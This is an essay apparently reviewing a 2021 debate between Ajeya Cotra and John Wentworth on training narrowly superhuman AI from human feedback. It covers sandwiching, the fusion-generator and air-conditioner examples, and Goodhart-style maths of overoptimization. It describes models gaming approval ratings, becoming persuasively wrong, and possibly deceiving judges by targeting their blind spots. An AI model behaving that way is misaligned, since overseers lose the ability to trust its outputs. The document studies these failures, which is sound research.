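# Judging a Narrowly Superhuman AI by Human Feedback Alone: When It Works and When It Fails

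## The 2021 exchange and its terms

Developers of AI language models rely heavily on human judgement. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. This method assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones, and the assumption weakens once a model is better at the task than its judges. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) used health advice to illustrate this problem. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. Cotra asked how people could get it to give the best health advice it could when they knew less medicine than that text contained.

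Cotra published the post in March 2021, speaking for herself and not for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where she worked. GPT-3 seemed to her to have the potential to give better health advice than a sick person would get by asking strangers on Reddit or Facebook, and certain ways of prompting it gave some evidence of that. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so it would tend to answer a question about a rash as a random internet user might, whether or not such a user would know anything about rashes. Cotra's problem was how to get the model to give the best advice it could, and how people who know less than the model could tell whether they had succeeded.

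Some models outperform people without raising this problem. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than the best humans, and Cotra thinks it probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. Their judgment isn't needed, because a computer can determine the winner from the rules of Go, and training on wins and losses is enough to bring out the program's full strength. Health advice has no comparable rule for judging success. Cotra calls a task "fuzzy" when no simple rule or program supplies an adequate training signal, and she counts summarising, question-answering and story-writing as fuzzy. She thinks driving is mostly not fuzzy, because simple measures such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of acceleration would probably be adequate.

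The usual tool for fuzzy tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already do the task to some degree. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an unrated answer. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the answers drift too far from the kind of text the model started with, because optimizing too hard for the score produces strange text. The only check on whether an answer is correct is what the raters notice. RLHF therefore directly raises approval, the rating that human judges give, and not quality,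 which is how good the answer actually is by the standard the judges would apply if they knew everything that matters.

The nearest existing example Cotra could point to was a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, who had used RLHF to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own, but they did not really go beyond what the raters could evaluate, since a rater can read a Reddit post and compare the summary with it. The researchers improved the ratings by fairly ordinary means, such as quality control, easier questions, training and better ways of pooling them. Cotra wanted projects where the outputs would be harder to check.

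Cotra proposed that researchers practise on existing large models. They would pick a fuzzy task at which a model could probably beat some reference group of people, such as paid online workers. Then they would find a way for those same people to train the model to do the task better than they could, and ideally better than they could recognise unaided. Making the model bigger wouldn't count, because the aim was to draw out ability it already had. Researchers also couldn't rely on their own knowledge of the subject in ways that wouldn't carry over to other subjects, and they had to argue or show that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were ten or a hundred times larger. Cotra acknowledges that this isn't the quickest way to a useful product. She wanted to prepare for a time when people have to supervise models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and she thought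 it safer to encounter the difficulties first with models too weak to do catastrophic harm.

### What "narrowly superhuman" means

One reader objected to the phrase "narrowly superhuman" in the comments under the post. If GPT-3 counts as superhuman at medical advice because it has absorbed more medicine than a layperson, the reader argued, then it is also superhuman at mechanics, chemistry and politics, so it is not narrow. The reader added that a Go program is narrow, and therefore has no hidden store of knowledge to draw out. The reader thought Cotra was actually interested in models that hold enough information to do better than they currently do.

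Cotra agreed that the name was awkward and said she would welcome a better one. She meant using a group of humans to align a model at a task the model can do better than they can. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on both the task and the group. GPT-3 might give better medical advice than online workers but worse advice than doctors, or write better horror stories than those workers but worse ones than horror authors. She also accepted that the idea rests on a strong suspicion that the model could do better, since the advice GPT-3 actually gave was unremarkable.

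That suspicion could be wrong in a particular case. The reader who raised the objection described a GPT-3 whose medical knowledge is so mixed up with the rest of its training data that nothing inside it separates sound advice from nonsense. However cleverly people rated its answers, they could not get good advice out of such a model, and someone would have to supply the truth from outside. The reader guessed that the real GPT-3 lay somewhere between this and a model that has a great deal of knowledge but imitates people who lack it. A poor answer looks the same either way, so it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training has failed to bring it out.

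The term "narrowly superhuman" has a further ambiguity, which matters more for judging. A model can be better than people at producing answers while they can still recognise a better answer, just as most people can't write a good thriller but know one when they read it. Or the model can surpass their judgement as well, so that the answer they prefer is no longer reliably the better one. Cotra remarked in the same discussion that if one insisted on a model able to outdo its trainers' evaluations, and not only their demonstrations, then as far as she could see nobody had yet published any work on the problem. In its plain sense, the term means that a model is better than the people judging it at a particular task, though not at everything, which leaves open whether they can judge its work.

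### Sandwiching

When judges know less than the model, it is hard for a researcher to tell whether a training method has worked. Cotra suggested working, for now, on tasks where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The researcher tries to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

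In one of Cotra's examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French, using demonstrations and feedback from people fluent in both languages. They then try to match that model's performance with people who are fluent in one of the languages and have only a dictionary for the other. In another example, people who can't program have to match the results that expert software engineers got from a coding model. Cotra lists several kinds of help the non-experts may have: models that explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, explanations from the model in terms the non-experts understand, and better methods of separating their good judgements from their mistakes.

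John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, insisted that the experts take no part in the training and that no data from them be used in it. He expected many readers to overlook this condition. Cotra endorsed it and said she should have stressed it more. Using experts only to grade the result gives the method some chance of carrying over to tasks where no human expert is good enough to help. If they also contributed to the training, the exercise would show only that experts can teach a model, which nobody doubts. Cotra's appendix discusses tasks beyond human expertise, using stock-picking as the example. Her working assumption is that techniques that had worked for people at several skill levels, in several subjects, would probably still work when a model moved slightly past the best humans. She said she was very unsure what work in that regime would look like.

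Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post but would be very hard. He gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem so far, and that nobody knew where it fell between pretty easy and very hard. Wentworth answered that everyday business already provides a lot of evidence. In his example, a company owner knows roughly what a contract should achieve but knows little law, while a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer would. Wentworth said that people have had centuries to fix this problem and have not done so.

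Sandwiching also assumes that experts and non-experts want the same thing. This is reasonable for medical advice, since patients and doctors largely agree on what good advice is for. Another commenter doubted that it holds for moral questions. If the non-experts on average oppose abortion and the experts on average support abortion rights, a method that gets the non-experts to train a model to express the experts' opinions hasn't corrected an error by the non-experts.

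### Wentworth's claim and the reply

Wentworth objected mainly to projects that lacked anything like sandwiching. He expected any version of Cotra's programme that judged its success "entirely by human feedback" to be "completely and totally doomed". He thought it would be useless at best, and at worst would harm alignment research more broadly. He reasoned that people can't reliably evaluate what such a model produces, so training on their ratings yields things that look good to them without being good. He added that, because investors and engineers are also human judges, these projects would have the most impressive demonstrations.

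A commenter replied that for many problems, evaluating a solution is far easier than finding one. The commenter gave the example of a room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry electric current without resistance and without extreme cold, and doubted that a model asked for one could come up with an answer that "looks good to a human but doesn't work". The commenter thought that in mathematics, physics and chemistry, whether a solution looks good is closely related to whether it works, but was much more worried about problems in biology, and certainly about problems concerning society.

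The reply concedes much of Wentworth's claim but disputes the word "any" for three fields. It gives no argument for drawing the line there beyond the one example.

### Two readings of "human feedback alone"

Suppose a model proposes a compound and a recipe for making it. On the narrow reading of "human feedback," physicists judge the proposal by reading it. The broad reading also lets them make the compound and measure its resistance before they judge. Either could be described as human feedback, because humans deliver the verdict in both cases.

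Much of the dispute depends on whether human feedback means only ratings from people who read the model's output, or also includes the results of testing it. Wentworth was attacking projects that train and grade a model on ratings, and in the work on Reddit summaries the raters only read text, which is the narrow reading. The superconductor example is persuasive mainly on the broad reading. A physicist who has only the recipe can reject absurd proposals but will struggle to tell a compound that works from a near miss, and the example feels safe because everyone assumes that a laboratory will try the recipe. If Wentworth meant the narrow reading and the other side meant the broad one, they can both be right about superconductors, because reading the proposal wouldn't be enough to judge it but measuring the material would.

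Cotra's own wording doesn't settle whether training is limited to human demonstrations and feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on a draft at the start of March, which Rob Bensinger excerpts in *MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*. In that draft, she asked how to train GPT-3 "using demonstrations and/or feedback from humans" who may understand less than it does. In the published post, she dropped that restriction and asked how to get the best advice by any means.

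The phrase "human feedback alone" is clearest in its narrow reading, which covers only people's opinion of a proposal, with no test of whether it works and no better-informed judge. The broad reading adds an outcome test, meaning a measurement, experiment, program run or formal proof check whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the proposal is. Sandwiching also falls outside the narrow reading, because people who know more grade the result.

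The two readings differ more in some fields than in others. They nearly coincide for mathematical proofs, because a mathematician who can follow every step of a proof has checked it by reading. They differ a lot for health advice. A rater can find the advice sensible in a minute, but an outcome test means following the patients who took it, perhaps for years, and some of them may be harmed along the way. The commenter's ranking of fields looks much like a ranking by how quickly and cheaply someone can run an outcome test, though the reply doesn't describe it that way.

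The distinction resolves only part of the disagreement. Wentworth wrote that people can't reliably evaluate *outcomes*. His example was a design for a fusion power generator, requested by someone who doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask the right questions. Someone could build that generator and measure its output precisely without discovering a danger that no one had thought to test for.

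## Why an answer that looks good may not be good

Wentworth made his claim in a comment of a few paragraphs and didn't lay out the reasoning step by step. It comes to three premises and two conclusions:

1. Training on human ratings selects for approval, so a model comes to produce whatever its judges rate highly.
2. Where the judges lack knowledge, approval and quality come apart.
3. Judges often don't know which questions would expose the difference.
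4. So the training produces proposals that look good to the judges and aren't good.
5. Engineers and investors are human judges too, so these failures will impress them.

The claim that training selects for approval is hard to dispute, because it nearly restates how RLHF works. The premise about missing knowledge needs more care. A judge who can't follow an answer can reject it or ask for a simpler explanation. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) made this point about code review. The risk comes less from code that a reviewer can see is too hard to check than from code the reviewer feels sure about after overlooking something. The commenter thought this was rare with good reviewers, though bugs still slip through. Ignorance is dangerous mainly when judges don't notice it, so a lot depends on whether they know what to ask.

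### The fusion power generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to GPT-3, for a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design does everything he hoped. He posts the plans on the internet, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But he never asked whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had, the model would have answered yes. Other people eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone can make a thermonuclear warhead at home.

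Wentworth blames ordinary human limits, since people don't fully know what they want and can't work through all the consequences of a change. Usually they lose some money or time as a result, but nobody can take back a published design. He also expects the problem to get worse as AI gets more useful. The dangers of a table saw are plain to its user, but people will want powerful AI mostly for problems too complicated for them, where dangers are hardest to see. He would therefore give designers more of the responsibility for safety. For example, some table saws stop when the blade touches skin. Their designers had to think about severed fingers once, whereas the user of an ordinary saw has to be careful on every cut.

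The scenario supports only part of the argument against human feedback. It illustrates how a judge can test a proposal, get a good result and still be wrong about whether to release it. Nothing in the scenario selects answers for human approval, since the model simply answers the question, and the generator does generate power. One reader asked Wentworth whether the AI mattered to the story, since a human inventor could publish the same design after years of work and overlook the same danger.

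One commenter objected that the problem is misuse of a dangerous technology, which would remain possible however well an AI did what its user wanted, and proposed tighter control over who can use such models. Wentworth has said that restricting access would be necessary but not enough, because a small group of well-meaning users could also release the generator without asking about bombs. Another commenter doubted that relying on people to be careful must end badly. This commenter thought accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, and could keep falling towards zero. That is a fair answer to Wentworth's general claim that users will always slip up, but it is weaker for the generator because the first mistake there is irreversible.

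A more direct remedy is to have the AI check that users understand the consequences of a request before it complies. In the fusion case, the AI would bring up the bomb without being asked, and keep talking until the user understood and approved the consequences for society. In Wentworth's story, the model would have answered truthfully, so it might have been enough for the user to ask what could go wrong if he published the plans. Wentworth doubts that people can generally rely on such questions. If a model replies that a design is safe and the user can't evaluate its reasons, the user is no better off for having asked. The remedy needs a model that tells the truth about dangers its user can't check, which training on ratings alone doesn't guarantee.

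### Contracts, mortgages and household goods

Cotra accepted that things which look good without being good are a major problem, but she expected a successful sandwiching project to impress machine-learning researchers considerably more than one that only collected ratings. Wentworth partly agreed, but he thought it is much easier to make something that looks impressive than to solve a hard problem. He therefore expected that if nobody solves the problem, the most impressive results will come from people who avoided it.

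For Cotra, everything depended on that "if", and she didn't think work that had barely begun was likely to fail. Despite his 80% prediction, Wentworth thought that sandwiching experiments were worth doing, because failed attempts might produce some of the conceptual progress he found missing. He based his pessimism on examples from ordinary business, including the contract drawn up by an owner and a lawyer.

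He had seen two similar cases himself. At a technology start-up, a product designer knows what the product should do and an engineer knows how to write the code, but a designer who can code and knows the existing software does far better. And a mortgage salesman who sincerely wants the best deal for a customer will probably arrange a worse mortgage than the customer would choose if they understood mortgages, because only the customer knows the details of their own life.

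These are recollections and expectations, unsupported by measurements, and Wentworth compares each pair with an ideal that few people reach. That comparison suits sandwiching, which aims to match the expert, but not the larger claim that projects judged by feedback alone are useless at best. Testing that claim requires comparing the owner who hires a lawyer with the owner who drafts the contract alone, and most owners are surely better off with the lawyer.

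By 2024 Wentworth had extended the claim to nearly everything he owned. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he lists goods such as his keyboard, water bottle, flip-flops and refrigerator, and says that if he researched one at random in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so the flaws don't affect sales and manufacturers have no reason to remove them. In one of his examples, his chair, desk and screen put his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, and the ache comes so much later that he has to work out what caused it.

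Several readers drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of goods. One reader could tell that a water bottle was watertight, and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either. Another said that people who look into popular products mostly find clever features, and that people gain hugely by relying on each other's work. A third thought hidden flaws mattered only if making a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing what was wrong with an existing one, since checking a solution can be hard and still be easier than finding one.

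Wentworth answered that a product can have many properties that are easy to check and still fail on one that isn't. With AI, he thinks one such failure is enough for disaster if people's survival depends on that property. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations in the way that people's do. He may well be right, but hidden flaws in household goods can't provide evidence that AI will have flaws this severe. A refrigerator with a hidden flaw is usually still worth having.

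In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, treats the same weakness as something to manage. He compares getting help from AI with hiring people. An employer may hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks this risk needs reducing and is more severe with AI, but that the greater severity doesn't change his overall approach.

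### The air conditioner

The best-documented everyday example is a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth describes a model with a single hose to the window, rated an average of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. It takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and blows the rest, now hot, out through the hose. Outdoor air, which is usually hot too, then leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose largely avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Buyers conclude that the single-hose machine works because the space in front of it is cool. Only 4 of the 104 reviewers gave it one star, and Wentworth found no review that mentioned the hot air coming in.

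Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on learning from human feedback, agreed that people can hide problems for a long time without fixing them, but he wasn't convinced by the example. He estimated the efficiency loss at 25 to 30% and guessed that buyers overestimated the machine's value by only about 10%. He thought many of them reasonably preferred one hose for convenience, as the product-review site Wirecutter often had. He was bothered that Wentworth had used a clever argument to dispute many people's reported experience and hadn't thought the conflict worth exploring.

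Wentworth then ran a test, reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He added a cardboard second hose to a one-hose air conditioner and hung thermometers around the room. He had predicted that the second hose would widen the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50% and probably double it. The gap widened by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high. Christiano had predicted 33 to 43%, so both predictions were too high.

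A run with the machine off explained most of this. The room was still about 13°F cooler than outdoors, so much of the gap had nothing to do with the air conditioner. Compared with that run, the machine on high fan cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling Wentworth had expected. He believes this second analysis, but he warned readers to be suspicious of it because he hadn't registered it beforehand. One critic was annoyed that he stood by his conclusion at all. The critic argued that the one-hose machine had done what people buy an air conditioner for, since by the critic's arithmetic it had brought the room down to about 66°F on a day of about 86°F.

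By Wentworth's figures, buyers had missed a flaw that a $20 hose could have fixed on a machine costing $300 to $500. They still got a cool room, so at worst they had delegated imperfectly. His experiment may illustrate his argument better. He knew the physics, used thermometers and committed to a prediction in advance, but the number he had chosen still mostly failed to measure what he cared about. Official ratings have a similar weakness. The US Department of Energy bases about 80% of its efficiency rating on a test where the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the leak hardly matters.

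Wentworth extrapolates from the air conditioner to a "Potemkin village world", in which highly capable AI puts all its resources into looking good and there is nothing behind the façade. Such a world would require much more than shoppers overlooking a hose. He accepts that there is a limit to how bad hidden problems can get in ordinary industries, because a real disaster would be obvious. He expects AI to be different because it will optimise far harder than any industry can, but the everyday cases are no evidence for that claim.

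### More time, or more copies of the judge

In 2021, Shah responded to the contract example by proposing to give the judge more time. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the owner who was already an expert. This is impractical in real life, but Shah saw some hope of a practical equivalent with AI in iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers hard questions with help from many copies of a model, developers train the model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats. In an idealised version called HCH, a person hands parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can hand smaller parts to further copies.

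Cotra illustrated the hope with the example of buying a house. Someone with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare them for safety, walkability, price and so on. Someone with many clones could have each clone examine one feature of one neighbourhood, have others combine the reports, and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems divide into manageable parts. He described HCH as more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which nobody ever thinks for long. Christiano said the arrangement would resemble one person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. Shah thought the resemblance needn't be exact, as long as a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert.

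A year of study and many copies aren't obviously equivalent. Studying law changes what the owner knows, including which questions lawyers have learned to ask, while the copies all start with the same gaps. Cotra's house example is easy to divide up because she can list in advance what matters about a neighbourhood. In the fusion generator example, some copy has to think of looking into bombs. That could easily happen with enough copies, including one whose whole job is to list dangers, but the scheme doesn't guarantee it.

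### Three kinds of failure

An approved answer can turn out badly in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The judges may believe a false answer. Wentworth gives medicine as an example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. He says that fewer than half of medical research findings replicate, and that doctors and patients keep using poor treatments because they expect small effects anyway and can't easily tell whether a treatment is working. Running a good enough outcome test can catch a false answer.

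The answer may also be true but respond to the wrong question. A lawyer can draft exactly what the owner described when the owner has described the wrong contract. Wentworth's thermometers correctly measured a temperature gap, but that gap wasn't what he needed to know. Repeating the same test doesn't help, because the answer will keep passing. Someone has to notice that the request or the measure was wrong.

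An answer may also do what the user really wanted but cause a harm that nobody looked for, as in the fusion generator scenario. Checking for the danger may be simple once someone has thought of it, and in that scenario it would have taken one question.

All three failures can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The mortgage salesman means well, and GPT-N would have disclosed the danger if its user had asked. Training on ratings can also lead a model to give persuasive false answers without meaning to mislead, because raters preferred such answers. Deliberate deception would make all three harder to catch, since a deceptive system could look for what its judges were least likely to check.

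## How selecting for approval magnifies judges' errors

Wentworth argues that because judges make mistakes, training on their ratings produces bad proposals. Mistakes alone don't establish this, since a judge who is right more often than not should still pick better proposals than chance would. But a proposal can win either because it is good or because its judges overrate it, and the more proposals compete, the more overrated the winner is likely to be. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple model shows how large the effect is and when it is large enough to support Wentworth's conclusion.

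### Picking the best-rated of many

In best-of-n selection, an AI writes n proposals for the same task and the judges take the one they rate highest. A proposal's approval A is its quality Q plus an error E. Assume Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations s_Q and s_E. The standard deviation of approval is then s_A = √(s_Q² + s_E²).

The winner's approval then averages m × s_A, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that in the normal case the part of a high rating that reflects quality is, on average, s_Q²/s_A², the variance of quality divided by the variance of approval. Multiplying the two gives:

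expected quality of the winner = m × s_Q² / s_A

For a thousand proposals, m is about 3.24. It grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), so doubling m requires raising the number of proposals to about the fourth power.

Judges' error has two parts. Individual error comes from one rater's haste or personal taste, and it averages out over a large panel. Shared error is what all the raters get wrong together, usually because none of them knows some relevant fact, and adding more raters does not reduce it. In the following example, quality and shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, individual error has a standard deviation of 3, and the judges choose among a thousand proposals.

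| Judges | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10.75 | 0.98 |
| A hundred raters | 4.69 | 2.24 |
| Unlimited raters | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| A perfect judge | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The single rater overrates the winner by almost 10 points, although the average error over all the proposals is zero. The winner is about one standard deviation better than a random proposal, so selection helps, but much less than the rating suggests. Going from one rater to a hundred more than doubles the winner's quality, but adding more raters can't raise it above 2.29, because they all share the remaining error.

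How a developer divides ratings among proposals also matters. A thousand ratings can come from one rater judging a thousand proposals or from ten raters each judging the same hundred. The ten raters pick a winner of quality about 1.47, compared with 0.98 for the single rater, even though they have far fewer proposals to choose from.

If the two errors are swapped, so that shared error has a standard deviation of 3 and individual error 1, one rater still gets 0.98, but unlimited raters get only 1.02. The raters would also agree with each other much more (the correlation between two raters' scores rises from 0.18 to 0.91), and a developer might easily mistake that agreement for accuracy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) likewise argues that stable ratings are not enough, because the gain depends on how good the top-scored items really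 are. Buyers of the one-hose air conditioner shared an error in this way, and another hundred reviews would probably still not have mentioned the hot air leaking in.

Errors that raters share do harm only when they favour some proposals over others, as blind spots can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Raters who overrate every proposal by ten points will still choose correctly.

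### When stronger selection stops helping

When errors are normally distributed, more proposals always mean a better winner, however large the errors are. This counts against Wentworth's claim that such projects are useless at best, but it depends on extreme errors being rare. Under a normal distribution, they are so rare that a very high rating most likely comes from a mix of quality and luck. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are much more common, and a very high rating most likely comes from one enormous error in judging a proposal of ordinary quality.

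Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in such cases selection can achieve nothing at all. They consider accepting only proposals whose approval exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold without limit. The expected quality of the accepted proposals falls back to that of a random proposal if:

- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean;
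- error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for it;
- very high quality is much rarer than very large error, so that the chance of quality above t, divided by the chance of error above t, still goes to zero after multiplying by t^p for some p greater than 1.

They show that expected quality instead rises without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

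Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find a similar division for best-of-n itself, assuming that quality is bounded. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches the best possible if errors are independent and normal, levels off below that if they are Laplace (with tails that shrink exponentially), and returns to the average if their tails are heavier. In simulations of up to 512 candidates, quality clearly rose and then fell with the heaviest-tailed errors. With a much milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who sees quality improve up to some n therefore can't conclude that it will keep improving.

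Kwa and colleagues mainly studied RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original text. With heavy-tailed ratings, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average rating while barely drifting, by very rarely giving a wildly overrated answer. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed ratings, the winner's rating can rise only slowly with n, although that rating can still be mostly error.

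It isn't clear that real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, found their scores consistent with light tails, and took this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. We can't infer from this how human judges' errors are distributed.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is more doubtful. If it holds, a better proposal has a better chance of winning, so the winner can't be worse on average than a random proposal. If error depends on quality, the winner can be worse than that, even when errors are normal. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors vary most among the worst proposals, strong enough selection picks the worst proposals. This could easily happen with human judges if bad proposals range from obvious nonsense to very persuasive mistakes while good ones all look fairly good.

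Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

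n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* drops to about 7. The formula is only approximate, but a modest increase in the spread of wrong answers' scores can evidently make a safe amount of selection harmful.

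### Measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers it would score higher, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern usually called overoptimization.

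They measured the amount of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from a thousand answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gain in gold score, R, fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β depend on the reward model and the training method. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more reliable under selection. Training on more comparisons also helped.

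The errors cannot have been both independent and normally distributed, because such errors would have produced no decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Having found light tails, Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error depends on quality.

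These curves measure how selection goes wrong when a reward model copies its raters imperfectly. They don't include the raters' own mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and it matters a lot for Wentworth's claim, which is about the raters' mistakes. One remedy for overoptimization is to train a new reward model on fresh ratings periodically. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting reinforcement learning over the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gain. But if the raters share a blind spot, each new reward model will learn it again.

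Later work has mostly supported the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of feedback, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. They find that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Selecting harder than the data can support therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization, and collecting more data brings steeply diminishing returns. The formula fitted well as they raised M from 600 to 300,000, though for their smallest model a plain logarithm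 fitted nearly as well. They too used a gold model in place of people.

How often the decline happens in practice is less settled. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on mathematics, science, coding and other tasks with checkable answers, and found that failures were rare and all in code generation. But they had only 32 answers per question, which would hide any decline that appears with more answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much worse case, in which a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

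### Counting in bits

Another argument for Wentworth's side counts possible proposals instead of modelling errors. Commenters made it under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post that proposes building an AI good enough to help find better alignment techniques. Suppose that, of all texts 10,000 bits long, 2^200 are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones is then correct with probability 1 in 2^100. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so narrowing the promising proposals to the correct ones takes 100 more bits of selection for correctness. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising can't supply those bits, because every remaining candidate already looks promising.

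The numbers are invented, and careful judges can reduce the gap. One commenter guessed that 2^300 proposals might survive a quick rating during training, but only 2^150 would survive five years of thought by a leading researcher. That would shrink the missing selection from 200 bits to 50. Fifty bits is still a lot, because even a perfect judge supplies only about 10 bits by choosing the best of a thousand proposals.

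A critic in the same discussion replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, since most of the persuasive texts a person could write are also wrong, yet people do write sound ones. Defenders answered that people don't pick at random from all persuasive texts, because they are trying to find the truth and can inspect their own reasoning. This seems right, but it gives up much of the argument, because an AI doesn't pick at random either. We need to know how many of the proposals that the AI writes and its judges approve are correct, and we can't learn that by counting possible texts. The argument does establish that once all the remaining proposals look equally good to the judges, any further improvement has to come from the AI or from some other test.

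### Errors that grow with the AI's skill

All these calculations assume a fixed distribution of errors. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the AI would have written anyway, but training changes what it writes. If a more capable AI gets better at finding what its judges overlook, the errors will grow along with its skill. In the worked example, suppose the standard deviation of shared error rises from 1 to 3 and quality varies as much as before. With unlimited raters, the winner's average quality drops from 2.29 to 1.02, but its average rating rises from 4.58 to about 10.25, which the judges would see as great progress.

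The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the real goal than weaker agents do. Some experiments with human raters have also found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. But Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. They warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. A more capable AI could also reduce judges' errors if it sets out its work so that they can check every step.

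## When checking a solution is easier than finding one

The reply that Wentworth received in 2021 relies on the fact that people can often recognise a solution they could never have found. Someone guessing a password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities to try, but a computer can test any one guess almost at once. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only means comparing it with the printed clues and looking for repeated digits. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 might divide by one prime after another and succeed only at the twenty-fourth, 89. Checking the answer "89 times 97" takes one multiplication. If the two primes have hundreds of digits each, multiplying them is still easy, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

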